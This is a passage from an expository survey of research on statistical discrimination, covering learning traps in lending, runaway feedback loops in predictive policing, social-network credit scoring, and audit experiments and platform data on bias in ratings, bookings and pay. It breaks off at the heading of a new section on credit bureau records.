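A lender that refuses a whole class of applicants stops learning whether they would repay. Suppose a lender breaks even if 90 percent of borrowers repay, and members of two groups would in fact both repay 95 percent of the time. The lender tries ten loans in each group. All ten borrowers in one group repay, but only eight in the other do. At a true repayment rate of 95 percent, there is about a 9 percent chance that eight or fewer of ten borrowers repay. A lender that trusts these records stops lending to the second group, so its estimate of that group's repayment rate stays at 80 percent permanently. If the lender had instead overestimated a group's repayment rate, it would keep lending to that group, see the defaults and correct its estimate.

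Economists call this a learning trap. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews several models of it. Komiyama and Noda treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose payoffs a gambler can learn only by playing them. A "greedy" gambler always plays the machine that has looked best so far and may never return to a good one that started badly. Komiyama and Noda show that permanently underestimating a group is unfair and can also be inefficient. In the lending example, the lender turns away profitable customers.

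*Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) explains why shared ratings may not replace prejudice with information, as hoped. Buyers choose which sellers to try, and a seller is rated only after someone tries them. If buyers avoid one group, the market can settle into a state where little is ever learned about its members.

The way out is to accept some people whom the current estimate would reject. That costs money at first, and since lenders share repayment records through credit bureaus, rivals benefit from one lender's experiment without paying for it. It is also hard to defend in some settings, since few people would want a judge to decide bail by tossing a coin, even if the data were useful.

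### Loops that run away

Uneven detection of misconduct can reinforce itself when past records determine where inspectors go next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past incidents to forecast where police will find crime, mainly PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used.

One model of police patrols uses an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, an officer patrols the matching district, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When both districts have the same crime rate, the final mix depends on chance and on the starting balls, so it is generally not half and half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely.

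With unequal crime rates, the outcome is certain and worse. If one district has a rate of 10 percent and the other 11 percent, the urn eventually sends the officer to the second district every day. Each colour grows in proportion to the number of its balls already in the urn, like money earning compound interest, so the colour with the slightly higher rate ends up making up almost all the balls. The researchers also ran the model on data from Oakland, California. They set the starting balls from past drug incidents recorded by police, and the crime rates from estimates of drug use based on public health data. For the two districts with the most incidents, the right split would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first, but the simulation sent all of them there.

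Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula sends about 54 percent of patrols to the 11 percent district, when the correct share is 52 percent. So a loop runs away completely only if everything in the records comes from the system's own decisions.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix. If 90 percent of patrols go to one district, the software should discard 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. The urn then converges on the true ratio of crime rates. Filtering PredPol's inputs in this way also improved its forecasts in simulations. The result assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in both districts. If residents of one district distrust the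 police and report less, the fix might not work.

The researchers expect similar loops in hiring and lending, but the harm differs. Police records contain only offences, so extra attention from police makes a district look worse. Loan records are mostly repayments, so extra attention from lenders usually makes borrowers look better, and the loop harms the people lenders overlook.

### What one round of lending does to the next

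Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled the effect of loans on credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p)

Borrowers gain from a loan on average if their probability of repaying it is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that probability to be at least 80 percent to break even. It therefore turns down borrowers between 67 and 80 percent, even though they would gain on average.

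In this model, using the same cut-off for everyone can still widen the gap between two groups' average scores. Suppose the lender accepts 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, and 90 percent of borrowers in each group repay. Borrowers gain 52.5 points on average, so the average score rises by 31.5 points across the first group and 15.75 across the second. The gap grows by almost 16 points in one round.

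Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to simulate a rule requiring equal lending rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, the rule led to so many loans to Black borrowers who were unlikely to repay that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, the lender was more cautious from the start, and the rule did not lower the average. A rule that equalised approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case.

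These results depend on the assumption that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. The model therefore includes the damage from a bad loan but not, for instance, the cost of turning to a more expensive lender. The researchers acknowledge that refusals could be harmful in some settings. They also found that if a lender underestimates a group, as in a learning trap, rules that raise the group's lending rate help under a wider range of conditions.

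In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the model to ask when a fairer policy also ends up costing the lender less. If the lender refuses an applicant on whom it expects to break even, the applicant returns with the same score and still brings no expected profit. If the lender accepts, the applicant will probably repay and return as a profitable customer. If they default, their score falls below the cut-off, and the lender loses nothing by refusing them next time.

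Lending somewhat more to a disadvantaged group can therefore pay for itself, provided that the policy doesn't also cut lending to the other group. If it does, the gain from one group has to exceed the loss from the other. On credit score data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than fairer ones once borrowers' scores had changed. However, if the lender measures its costs by wrong predictions instead of profits, its results may improve because borrowers have become worse risks, so a gain for the lender doesn't necessarily mean that borrowers are better off.

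### Scores that count a person's friends

All these models base a person's score on what happened to that person. Some lenders also look at the person's friends. Lenddo, a company that operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, reportedly scored people partly on who their friends were on social networks and on information about those friends. Fortune (2015) reported that Facebook received a patent in August 2015 describing a blunter method, in which a lender would reject an application if the average credit rating of the applicant's contacts fell below a minimum. Facebook had bought the patent, along with others, from Friendster, an early social network. The patent does not show that anyone used the method.

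The argument for such data rests on homophily. If people tend to befriend others who are about as creditworthy as themselves, a friend's record is evidence about the applicant. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, worked out how much weight it should get. Let y be the applicant's own record, n the number of friends, and c the accuracy of a record (one divided by the variance of its error). On a scale where the true creditworthiness of two friends typically differs by about one unit, the best estimate is

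estimate = [c × y + c/(c + 1) × sum of friends' records] ÷ [c + c/(c + 1) × n]

With c equal to 1 and three friends, the applicant's own record has a weight of 0.4 and each friend's has a weight of 0.2. Suppose Ruth and Clara both have a record worth 650 points. Ruth's friends have 700, 720 and 740, and Clara's have 560, 580 and 600.

Ruth: 0.4 × 650 + 0.2 × (700 + 720 + 740) = 692

Clara: 0.4 × 650 + 0.2 × (560 + 580 + 600) = 608

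A lender with a cut-off of 640 would accept both Ruth and Clara on their own records, but only Ruth once it included their friends' scores. Under the patent's method with a minimum of 600, the lender would reject Clara without looking at her own record, because her friends' scores average 580.

The formula assumes that people choose friends who resemble them in creditworthiness. If they also choose friends of their own race, or mostly meet people from their own neighbourhood, their friends' records partly reflect the group's average, much as a postcode does. Suppose the average score is 700 in a majority and 650 in a minority, and 80 percent of everyone's friends belong to their own group. If people choose friends within each group without regard to credit, a majority applicant's friends average 690 points and a minority applicant's 660. With a weight of 0.6 on friends' scores, the minority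 applicant would score 18 points lower than a majority applicant with an identical record.

Network data can nevertheless help people whom ordinary scores serve badly. In the model with c equal to 1, the records of three friends contain one and a half times as much information as one record of the applicant's own, so someone who has never borrowed could get a usable score. People with poor records but solvent friends also gain. Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues argue in *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (2020) that mobile phone data could likewise bring more people into the financial system. INFORMS went further in a press release, *No credit history?* (2016), announcing that social network data increases the supply of credit to society as a whole.

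Wei and colleagues are more guarded, because people may change their friends once they know that lenders are looking. In their model, people turn down some friendships with lower scorers. Someone who would otherwise have N friends on average keeps more than N − λ of them, where λ measures how much people care about their score compared with friendship. If N is 10 and λ is 2, people keep between eight and ten friends on average. The remaining friends resemble them more closely, which makes scores more accurate, but having fewer friends makes scores less accurate. With these numbers, accuracy improves if c is at least 1.25 and worsens if c is 1 or less. People's reactions therefore reduce the method's accuracy most where individual records are poor, which is where lenders would most want to use it.

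In a version with only high-risk and low-risk borrowers, the high-risk ones start to avoid one another, since each risky friend makes the lender more suspicious. But if people stand to lose friends over a bad score, some will work harder to get their finances in order, and in the model that effort can improve everyone's creditworthiness. Wei and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not test them on loans.

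## Experiments on whether ratings reduce or pass on bias

The model of the home-rental platform assumed that hosts stop discriminating once a guest has a good review. Experimenters can test this by inventing people who differ only in name and record, randomly choosing who sees which version, and comparing the responses. Any consistent difference must then come from the name or the record.

### What a first review does for a guest

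Airbnb lets people rent out homes or rooms to travellers. In the mid-2010s its hosts saw a guest's name, and often a photo, before they accepted or refused. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky wrote to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities from twenty guest accounts with no photo and no reviews. The accounts were identical except that ten had distinctively white names and ten had distinctively Black names. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of requests from guests with white names and 42 percent from guests with Black names, an adverse impact ratio of 0.84.

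The gap was much the same for cheap and expensive homes, for shared and separate ones, and for hosts with one property or several. It disappeared among the 29 percent of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminate, although the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Distinctively Black names can suggest a lower social class, so class may explain part of the gap. The typical host who turned a guest away gave up an estimated $65 to $100 in rent.

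Edelman and colleagues doubted that reviews would end discrimination against Black guests on Airbnb. Hosts turned down ordinary users about as often as the test accounts, which had no reviews, so the lack of reviews did not seem to matter much. Every user also starts without reviews, and whatever makes hosts refuse Black guests may also lead them to write those guests worse reviews.

Cui, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, tested the first of these doubts. They ran four experiments with 1,801 Airbnb hosts between September 2016 and April 2018, and in each one they added something to half of the guest accounts. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, hosts in the first experiment accepted 47.9 percent of requests from guests with white names and 28.8 percent from guests with Black names when the accounts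 had no reviews. With one positive review, the rates were 56.2 and 58.1 percent. The review raised acceptance by about 8 percentage points for white names and 29 for Black names.

In the second experiment, a review that was not positive still reduced a gap of 21.4 points to one the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A review with no text also narrowed the gap significantly. When guests without reviews wrote that they were neat and friendly, white names kept an advantage of 12.8 points, about the same as without the claim.

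These results bear on why hosts discriminate. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which people dislike dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which they know little about a person and rely on their beliefs about the group. A blank review gives a host who worries about damage or noise a reason to change his mind, because it shows that another host let this guest stay, but it gives no such reason to a host who simply dislikes Black guests. Cui and colleagues also suggest that hosts may be more inclined to accept a guest when they see that others have done so, but their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

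The first experiment is good evidence that a review narrows the gap a lot, but weaker evidence that it eliminates it, because the samples were small. If the four experiments were about equal in size, each acceptance rate is based on roughly 110 hosts, and the margin of error on the difference between two rates is about 13 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a clear advantage for reviewed Black guests to a remaining advantage of about 11 points for white guests.

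### Reputation against similarity

People also tend to trust those who resemble them. In *Study examining Airbnb users and data suggests that reputation can offset social bias*, Martinovich (2017) describes how a Stanford team led by Bruno Abrahao tested whether reputation could outweigh that tendency among nearly 9,000 Airbnb users. Each participant saw mock profiles of other users and decided how many credits to invest in each one, as a measure of trust. When the profiles differed mainly in traits such as age, gender and marital status, participants invested more in people like themselves. When the researchers added profiles of people entirely unlike the participant but with better star ratings and more reviews, participants invested significantly more in those.

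That comparison shows that a better reputation can outweigh similarity, but not that equal reputations earn equal trust, since dissimilar users were trusted more only when their reputations were better. The team also examined a million Airbnb interactions and found that hosts with better reputations attracted more varied guests. This fits the experiment, but better hosts might also attract varied guests for other reasons.

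Reputation helped less in an experiment on shared car journeys in Europe. In *No matter what the name, we're all the same*, Abramova (2022) asked people to choose between hypothetical offers that varied in the driver's name, a fellow passenger's name, the driver's experience, the reviews and the price. Men with Middle Eastern names were at a disadvantage both as drivers and as fellow passengers, and good reviews and lower prices only partly made up for it. People might choose differently for a real journey, but the result suggests that some of the bias remains even when people have more information. Abramova also cites research on eBay in which prices differed by race only for sellers with low feedback scores, which looks more like the Airbnb result.

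### How a good record can reverse the gap

The gap closed in the Airbnb experiments, but in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) found one that reversed on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum with nearly 350,000 users. Readers vote posts up or down. Users earn five points for each upvote on a question they post and ten for each upvote on an answer, and their total appears beside every post.

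The researchers wrote original questions and posted half of them from new accounts with no points. For the other half, they built up accounts until their points put them in the top quarter of the forum, then randomly assigned them male or female usernames. Questions posted under female names earned fewer points than those under male names when the accounts were new, but more when the accounts were established. The researchers also posted answers from new accounts, and these did about equally well under male and female names.

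Readers' beliefs about women explain the pattern better than a dislike of rewarding them. Dislike should have produced a gap on answers as well as questions, and the gap should have persisted among established accounts. Expectations can affect ratings of questions more because whether a question is interesting is a matter of judgement, while whether an answer is correct is fairly clear. In the formula for noisy signals given earlier, the reliability r is higher for answers, so the group mean counts for less.

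The reversal takes one more step. Suppose readers believe that men's work averages 50 and women's 40, and that r is 0.5, so a reader's verdict is halfway between the group average and how good the post looks. To receive a verdict of 60, a man's post must look like a 70 and a woman's like an 80. A woman with the same record as a man has therefore done better work. A second reader then judges the two authors' ability, giving a weight of 0.4 to the earlier post and 0.6 to the group average. The post's weight is a little below 0.5 because one good post may be luck.

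| The second reader | Estimate for the man | Estimate for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Believes men are better, like the first reader, and knows that the first reader did | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 |
| Believes men and women are equally good, and assumes the first reader did too | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 |
| Believes men and women are equally good, but knows that the first reader was biased | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 |

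When everyone shares the same belief and knows it, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 but cannot reverse. The researchers prove that this holds generally in their model, whether the shared belief is true or false. Women come out ahead only if some readers think that others hold women to too high a standard. Since the two kinds of reader disagree about the same facts, at least one of them must be wrong, so the researchers take the reversal as a sign of biased beliefs.

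This inference holds only if other causes are ruled out. For example, if weak female users gave up sooner than weak male users, women with long records would be better on average, and readers could favour them without being mistaken. The researchers found in the forum's data that men and women with similar records left at similar rates. They also found no sign that women's ability varied more or less than men's. They acknowledge that the result does not show which mistaken belief is responsible.

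The reversal also does not make up for the earlier discrimination. In the last row of the table, the woman gets a higher estimate because her work was better, and the women whose work looked like a 70 never got the verdict of 60. A platform that compared only its established users could conclude that it favours women.

### Whether the raters themselves are biased

All these experiments test how people respond to a record. Ratings can also pass on bias if raters score some groups lower for the same work, and the experimental evidence on whether they do is mixed.

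Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*, expected to find race and gender bias in ratings and then look for ways to reduce it. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to rate good and bad versions of freelance writing on a five-star scale. Each piece came with a photo of its supposed author, who was Black or white and male or female. Raters gave the good work 0.64 stars more than the bad, but their ratings did not differ significantly by the supposed author's race or gender.

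The team suspected a problem with the design and changed it three times. They used typical Black and white names instead of calling everyone "Alex", made the bad work as long as the good work, and had each rater judge four authors instead of one. Finally, they replaced critiques of school essays with short biographies of musicians. Each experiment had between 105 and 250 raters. In every experiment, the raters distinguished good work from bad, and ratings never differed by more than 0.07 stars by race or gender.

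The experiments could have missed a real bias, so the team calculated the probability that they had missed one of 0.2 stars or more. For race the probability was 18 percent in the first experiment and between 1 and 4 percent in the other three. For gender it ranged from 3 to 18 percent, so the evidence that there was no such gender bias is weaker. The team chose 0.2 stars because a drop of that size would not ruin an excellent worker but could hurt a good one. Leaked documents suggested that Uber dropped drivers whose average fell below about 4.6, and a 0.2-star penalty would put a driver who deserved 4.75 below that cutoff, at 4.55.

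Thebault-Spieker and colleagues consider several explanations for their result. Their raters had not ordered the work and had nothing at stake. The raters were also online workers themselves, who may sympathise with other workers or be used to judging only the task. The photos were very uniform, which may have removed cues that trigger bias in real profiles. Finally, star ratings may be fairly free of bias. In a ride-hailing experiment they cite, Black passengers waited longer for a car but received about the same star ratings as white passengers from the drivers who picked them up. However, those drivers had accepted the trip, so they may not have included the most prejudiced drivers.

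*How Unbecoming of You* examined bias in ratings of ride-hailing drivers. Greenwood, Adjerid and Angst told 919 people, also recruited on Mechanical Turk, that they were helping a new company called Agile Rides. Each saw a driver's photo, car and past ratings, and rated the driver out of seven stars. They then read a detailed account of a ride with that driver, which went either well or badly, and rated the driver again.

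Neither the first ratings nor those after a good ride differed by gender. A bad ride lowered ratings by about 2.6 stars for male drivers and 3.0 for female drivers, and in the full analysis the extra penalty for women was 0.42 stars. Women received this extra penalty when the problem was cleanliness, driving style or navigation, which the researchers regard as tasks with strong gender associations, but not when the driver was slow at the pick-up or unhelpful with luggage.

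White men accounted for most of the difference, with an extra penalty of 0.73 stars. Even when a driver had high past ratings, white men took nearly 1.2 stars more off a woman than off a man for a bad ride. The 1.2-star figure is much less certain than the overall result because it probably comes from about 200 raters spread over eight combinations of driver and ride.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues compared authors by gender across good and bad work together, so a penalty of 0.42 stars that applied only to bad work would show up as 0.21 stars on a seven-star scale. That is about 0.14 stars on a five-star scale, below the 0.2 stars they set out to exclude. The penalty would be even harder to see on a real platform, where most rides go well. If one ride in ten went badly, women's average would be only about 0.04 stars lower on the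 seven-star scale. This would matter mainly to drivers near a cut-off, especially those who had a run of bad luck early on.

### Records that carry bias into the next decision

Even if raters and readers treat every record alike, the records themselves can still contain earlier bias. The iterated audit mentioned earlier measures how much of it remains. In an ordinary audit, researchers send employers matching applications under different names and count the replies. In their later work on systemic discrimination, Bohren and colleagues did this for two stages of a career, then worked out how the first stage affects the second.

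The researchers sent about 1,000 applications for entry-level jobs at national car-industry firms that earlier research had linked to large racial gaps. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had held one job at a similar firm.

| | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

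Like a review on Airbnb, experience therefore helps Black applicants more than white ones and removes most of the gap among those who have it, but employers decide who gets it. To estimate how many applicants of each race would reach the second stage with work experience, the researchers also collected job advertisements to measure the number of openings in each area, and surveyed 107 hiring managers about how often callbacks lead to an offer. The managers said that 55 percent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants would end in an offer.

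By a rough calculation, a white applicant without experience has about a 14 percent chance (25.6 × 0.55) of getting any one job, and a Black applicant about 7 percent. If applicants try for eight jobs each, the median number of openings, about 70 percent of the white applicants and 45 percent of the Black ones will find work. With one opening the figures are 14 and 7 percent, and with thirty they are 99 and 90 percent. The racial gap in experience is therefore largest where jobs are neither very scarce nor plentiful.

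Bohren and colleagues found that, at the median, the total racial gap in the second stage was nearly twice what an ordinary audit of that stage would show. The audit would miss the part of the gap that came from the difference in experience. The researchers chose firms known for discriminating, so the effect may be a different size at other employers. In such a market, a policy aimed at the first job would do more than one aimed at later hiring, where most of the direct discrimination has already disappeared.

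Their second experiment concerned a record in words. They gave a large language model, a program that generates text, the same résumés under male and female names and had it write recommendation letters. The letters differed in the ways that researchers had earlier found in letters by people. One described a man as having "independently spearheaded projects", while another praised a woman for having "reliably developed and maintained" software. The researchers then showed applications to 296 managers who hire for technical jobs, in three versions:

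- a man's name with a letter written for a man;
- a woman's name with that same letter, after changing the name and pronouns;
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman.

Managers rated the first two versions about equally, so a woman's name alone made no significant difference. They rated the third version 0.29 standard deviations below the first on the likelihood of hiring, and 0.31 below it on expected pay. Nearly all of the gap came from the letter, so hiding the names from managers would have left it in place. The researchers also measured how often the letters used words linked to ability, leadership and independence. Those counts explained almost none of the gap, so checking letters for a list of suspect words could miss the problem.

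### Reviews that guests have to earn

Because Cui and colleagues assigned reviews at random, they can say that a review caused hosts to change their behaviour. But they placed reviews on Black and white accounts alike, whereas real newcomers have to earn them, as in the model of the home-rental platform. In their first experiment, the acceptance rates for accounts without reviews were close to the 50 and 30 percent assumed in that model, so Black newcomers would fall behind in much the same way.

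The experiments also leave out newcomers who give up after a few refusals. In the room-booking experiments, the researchers only asked whether a room was available, so no guest stayed or received a review. Greenwood and colleagues' passengers imagined their ride, and the raters in the freelance-writing experiments judged work that someone else had supposedly ordered. Even the iterated audit combines two separate sets of applications by calculation and does not follow any worker from one job to the next.

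Most of these experiments also recorded only a single response. Hosts may treat a fifth review differently from a first, and a platform's users may learn to discount reviews if nearly everyone has a good one. An experiment that followed real newcomers for a year or more, and helped some of them get a first review, would come closer to measuring how a rating system affects the gap between groups.

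## What the records of rating platforms show over time

Platform records follow real newcomers for months or years. They cover far more transactions than any experiment, and the people in them had to earn their ratings. But nobody assigned names or reviews at random, so a gap between two groups may come from customers' bias or from a difference the records leave out.

### How 0.07 stars became nine cents in the dollar

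In *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles describe a study they published in *Nature* in 2025. They studied a platform in the United States and Canada where people hire workers for jobs around the home. Across 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

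A gap of 0.07 stars matters more than it seems to, because 85 percent of ratings were five stars, according to *Thumbs Up*, an account from Rice Business, the school where Jun works. The average therefore depends on the few ratings that fall short. White workers were 0.21 stars below the maximum and non-white workers 0.28, a third more. A customer may mean four stars as praise, but on such a platform that rating lowers the worker's average.

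The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and a small drop in rating could move a worker into a lower pay bracket. Suppose, for illustration, that workers who average at least 4.75 stars get $25 an hour and the rest get $20. Suppose also that the averages within each group have a standard deviation of 0.07 stars, roughly what one would expect after a hundred ratings per worker. About 72 percent of white workers and 33 percent of non-white workers would then be in the higher bracket. White workers would earn an average of $23.60 an hour and non-white workers $21.65, or 8 percent less.

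The platform later replaced the stars with a choice of thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change, so customers and workers could not prepare for it. Afterwards, 95.9 percent of white workers' ratings and 95.4 percent of non-white workers' ratings were positive, and the pay gap disappeared. According to Rice Business, the gap closed for new workers. Workers who had joined earlier may still have been affected by their old star ratings.

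The researchers think a five-star scale lets customers take off a star and still consider the rating good. On the two-point scale, customers judge only whether the worker did the job well. An obvious objection is that a coarser scale would hide a real difference in quality just as effectively as it hides bias, since most customers who used to give four stars presumably switched to a thumbs up.

In follow-up experiments, participants rated identical work by white and non-white workers. On the five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. Such beliefs affected ratings less when participants gave a thumbs up or down, or when they used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. So bias can produce a gap like the one on the platform, and asking a simple question can reduce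 it, but the experiments cannot show that bias produced the whole gap.

The result is compatible with the experiments in which paid raters showed no racial bias. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues designed theirs to rule out a difference of 0.2 stars, about three times the gap on the home-services platform, so they could have missed a gap that small. Botelho and colleagues make a similar point about sample size, and say that people who know researchers are watching may hide their prejudice. Their own evidence covers male workers on a single platform and was collected in 2022. The Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre at the University of Toronto, suggests that the change of scale might also reduce bias by gender, age or disability, but the study did not test this.

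### Restaurant servers and freelancers

Gaps of about the same size appear in restaurants. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes how Masoud Kamalahmadi, Yong-Pin Zhou and a co-author studied 25 restaurants in an American chain. Diners paid on a tablet and could then rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Managers used these ratings of the restaurant to evaluate servers.

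In 259,281 responses from 2016, minority servers scored 0.6 percent lower than white servers, and women scored 0.8 percent lower than men. The median server averaged 8.75, so a 0.8 percent gap is about 0.07 points. Losing 0.1 points would move a median server to the 42nd percentile and raise their risk of losing shifts.

The restaurants assigned tables in rotation, so servers of every group got a similar mix of diners, an advantage that few platforms offer. The researchers also held constant each server's experience, speed, sales and workload. They could not observe accents or personality, so they compared members of the chain's loyalty programme with other diners. If servers' unobserved traits caused the gaps, the gaps should be the same in both sets of diners.

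The researchers concluded that the racial gap came mainly from diners' uncertainty about servers they did not know, and that the gender gap came from people giving women lower status in the job. The test is not conclusive, because regular diners may also mind an unfamiliar accent less than new ones do.

Records from freelance sites also show gaps, but these are harder to interpret. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, 2017) collected about 13,500 profiles in late 2015 from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with errands and housework, and Fiverr, which sells online work such as logo design. Paid labellers judged each worker's race and gender from the profile photo. On Fiverr's five-star scale, Black and Asian workers had lower ratings than white workers with similar profiles, while women had higher ratings than men. Black workers on Fiverr also had over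 a third fewer reviews.

TaskRabbit complicates the home-services result because it already used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and still had a racial gap. White workers there averaged 98 percent positive ratings and Black workers 97 percent, a small difference that was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for workers' experience and activity. Changing the rating scale may therefore shrink a gap without removing it everywhere.

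Many factors could confound these comparisons. Fiverr's workers live all over the world, and the statistical model controlled for how many languages they spoke but not for their country. Hannák and colleagues did not know where TaskRabbit's customers lived, so a preference for local workers could look like racial bias. On the other hand, they compared workers with the same "Elite" status, which requires 98 percent positive reviews. If bias kept some Black workers from becoming Elite, that comparison understates the effect of bias.

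### Ratings that minorities struggle to get

All of those workers had already found a customer. Kas and colleagues studied the earlier step of being accepted, using every interaction on a platform where people rent out their motorcycles. Owners accept minority renters less often, and renters can collect ratings only after an owner accepts them. As in the model of home rentals, ratings could therefore close the gap among renters who have them while a gap remains overall.

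On the motorcycle platform, the reputation system did not reduce the initial inequality between otherwise comparable renters of different ethnicities. Kas and colleagues therefore advise platforms to help people collect ratings and to make those ratings more useful.

### A gap that grew with every class

*Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, followed about 3,500 teachers through their first 12 weeks on an online teaching platform. In the first week, African-American teachers received 30.2 percent fewer bookings than white teachers with similar experience, education and interview scores. Over the 12 weeks, the gap widened by 1,007 percent.

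The 1,007 percent figure measures growth in the gap in bookings per day. The gap began at about 0.108 bookings a day, or three classes every four weeks. By week 12 it had widened by 1.088 bookings a day, about ten times the starting gap, to roughly 1.2 bookings a day, or eight classes a week. African-American teachers' percentage disadvantage could not have grown elevenfold, because nobody can receive more than 100 percent fewer bookings.

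A gap in bookings can widen with no increase in bias, because teachers build up regular students. Suppose one teacher attracts five new students a week and another attracts four, and 60 percent of new students go on to book one class every week. In the first week the teachers give five and four classes, a gap of one. By week 12 they give 38 and 30.4, a gap of 7.6, although the second teacher still gives 20 percent fewer.

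The platform's records fit this account fairly well. The table shows how much the daily gap had grown since the first week and which kind of booking caused the growth.

| Week | Growth in the daily gap | From new students | From returning students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.111 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| 8 | 0.736 | 0.182 | 0.554 |
| 12 | 1.088 | 0.259 | 0.829 |

At first the gap grew mostly because new students chose white teachers. By the end, returning students accounted for three quarters of the growth.

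Star ratings contributed little to the gap between white and African-American teachers. Students rated only 23 percent of classes, and gave five stars to 99.1 percent of the white teachers' rated classes and 98.6 percent of the African-American teachers'. The number of classes a teacher had taught, which appeared on the profile page, was more informative. New students were less likely to book African-American teachers even when the two groups had similar records. White teachers therefore built up their class counts faster, which brought them more new students. In the earlier model of home rentals, the gap faded because a guest needed only one review, but a class count can keep rising.

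The researchers checked whether African-American teachers offered fewer classes. Their total openings did not fall significantly behind, but by week 12 their prime-time openings had fallen behind by 0.4 a day. That could be a result of weak demand as well as a cause of it, and the gap in bookings had opened long before.

They also calculated that an unrecorded difference between teachers could explain the first-week gap only if it mattered about six times as much as all the recorded characteristics together, including pay, experience, education and interview scores. This is reassuring as long as the unrecorded traits are related to race in much the same way as the recorded ones.

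Students were 3.7 percentage points less likely to rebook an African-American teacher after the first class and 6.9 points less likely after the second, but there was no significant difference after three or more classes. The early gap could be bias that fades as students get to know a teacher, or some students may have liked the first lessons less.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the process magnifies any initial disadvantage, whatever its cause. Women on the platform started 0.078 bookings a day behind men and averaged 0.343 behind over the 12 weeks, a gap more than four times as large. In percentage terms, their disadvantage rose only from 18 to 26 percent.

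This is the main reason platform records look worse than the review experiments, which did not count the customers people lose while building a reputation. An audit of teachers' first week on the teaching platform would have found a gap of less than one class a week.

### Hosts who do better with more reviews

Some platform records, like the more hopeful experiments, suggest that ratings and reviews can reduce ethnic gaps. Laouénan and Rathelot (2022), in *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, found that Airbnb hosts from minority groups charged 3.2 percent less than other hosts for comparable homes in the same neighbourhood. They estimated that guests' mistaken beliefs about minority hosts explained three quarters of this gap, and that it would disappear if guests knew everything about a listing. In an earlier version of the research, summarised by the British think tank Social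 Market Foundation, the price gap was not significant among listings with more than twenty reviews. Population Europe, a network of research centres, reports that ethnic gaps also seem to vanish among the highest-rated drivers offering rides online.

Hosts can charge the same prices but get different numbers of bookings, however. UCLA Anderson Review's *Racial Minority Hosts on Airbnb Profit Less* describes Yiyang Zeng's analysis of American listings from 2015 to 2023. Black hosts charged 1.5 percent less than white hosts in the same ZIP code and still received 8.5 percent fewer bookings. Better star ratings raised prices and bookings more for white hosts than for minority hosts, the opposite of what the review experiments would suggest.

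Black hosts were also 11.9 percent more likely to leave the site. If the hosts who struggle most leave, the gap among those who reach twenty reviews will be smaller than the gap among everyone who started. This is less of a worry for Laouénan and Rathelot's result on prices, because they also used data that followed listings over time.

Airbnb gives a "Superhost" badge to hosts who meet certain standards, which allows a cleaner comparison because hosts who just qualify differ little from those who just miss. *Market Design Choices, Racial Discrimination, and Equitable Microentrepreneurship in Digital Marketplaces* uses this cut-off to estimate that the badge raised reservations by 17.23 percent for Black hosts and 6.93 percent for others. Guests could already see the information behind the badge, so it may work by saving them from reading reviews. As on the motorcycle platform, hosts benefit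 only if they first meet the standards.

Events outside a platform can also help to separate bias from differences in quality. *The Evolution of Discrimination in Online Markets* found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, hosts with distinctively Asian names lost 20 percent of their guests relative to hosts with distinctively white names, which cost them between $180 and $330 a month. A lasting difference in the quality of their homes could not explain a sudden fall. The comparison could still be misleading if hosts with Asian names had closed their calendars more often, or had homes in places that travellers were avoiding.

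## What credit bureau records show about race, family wealth and place

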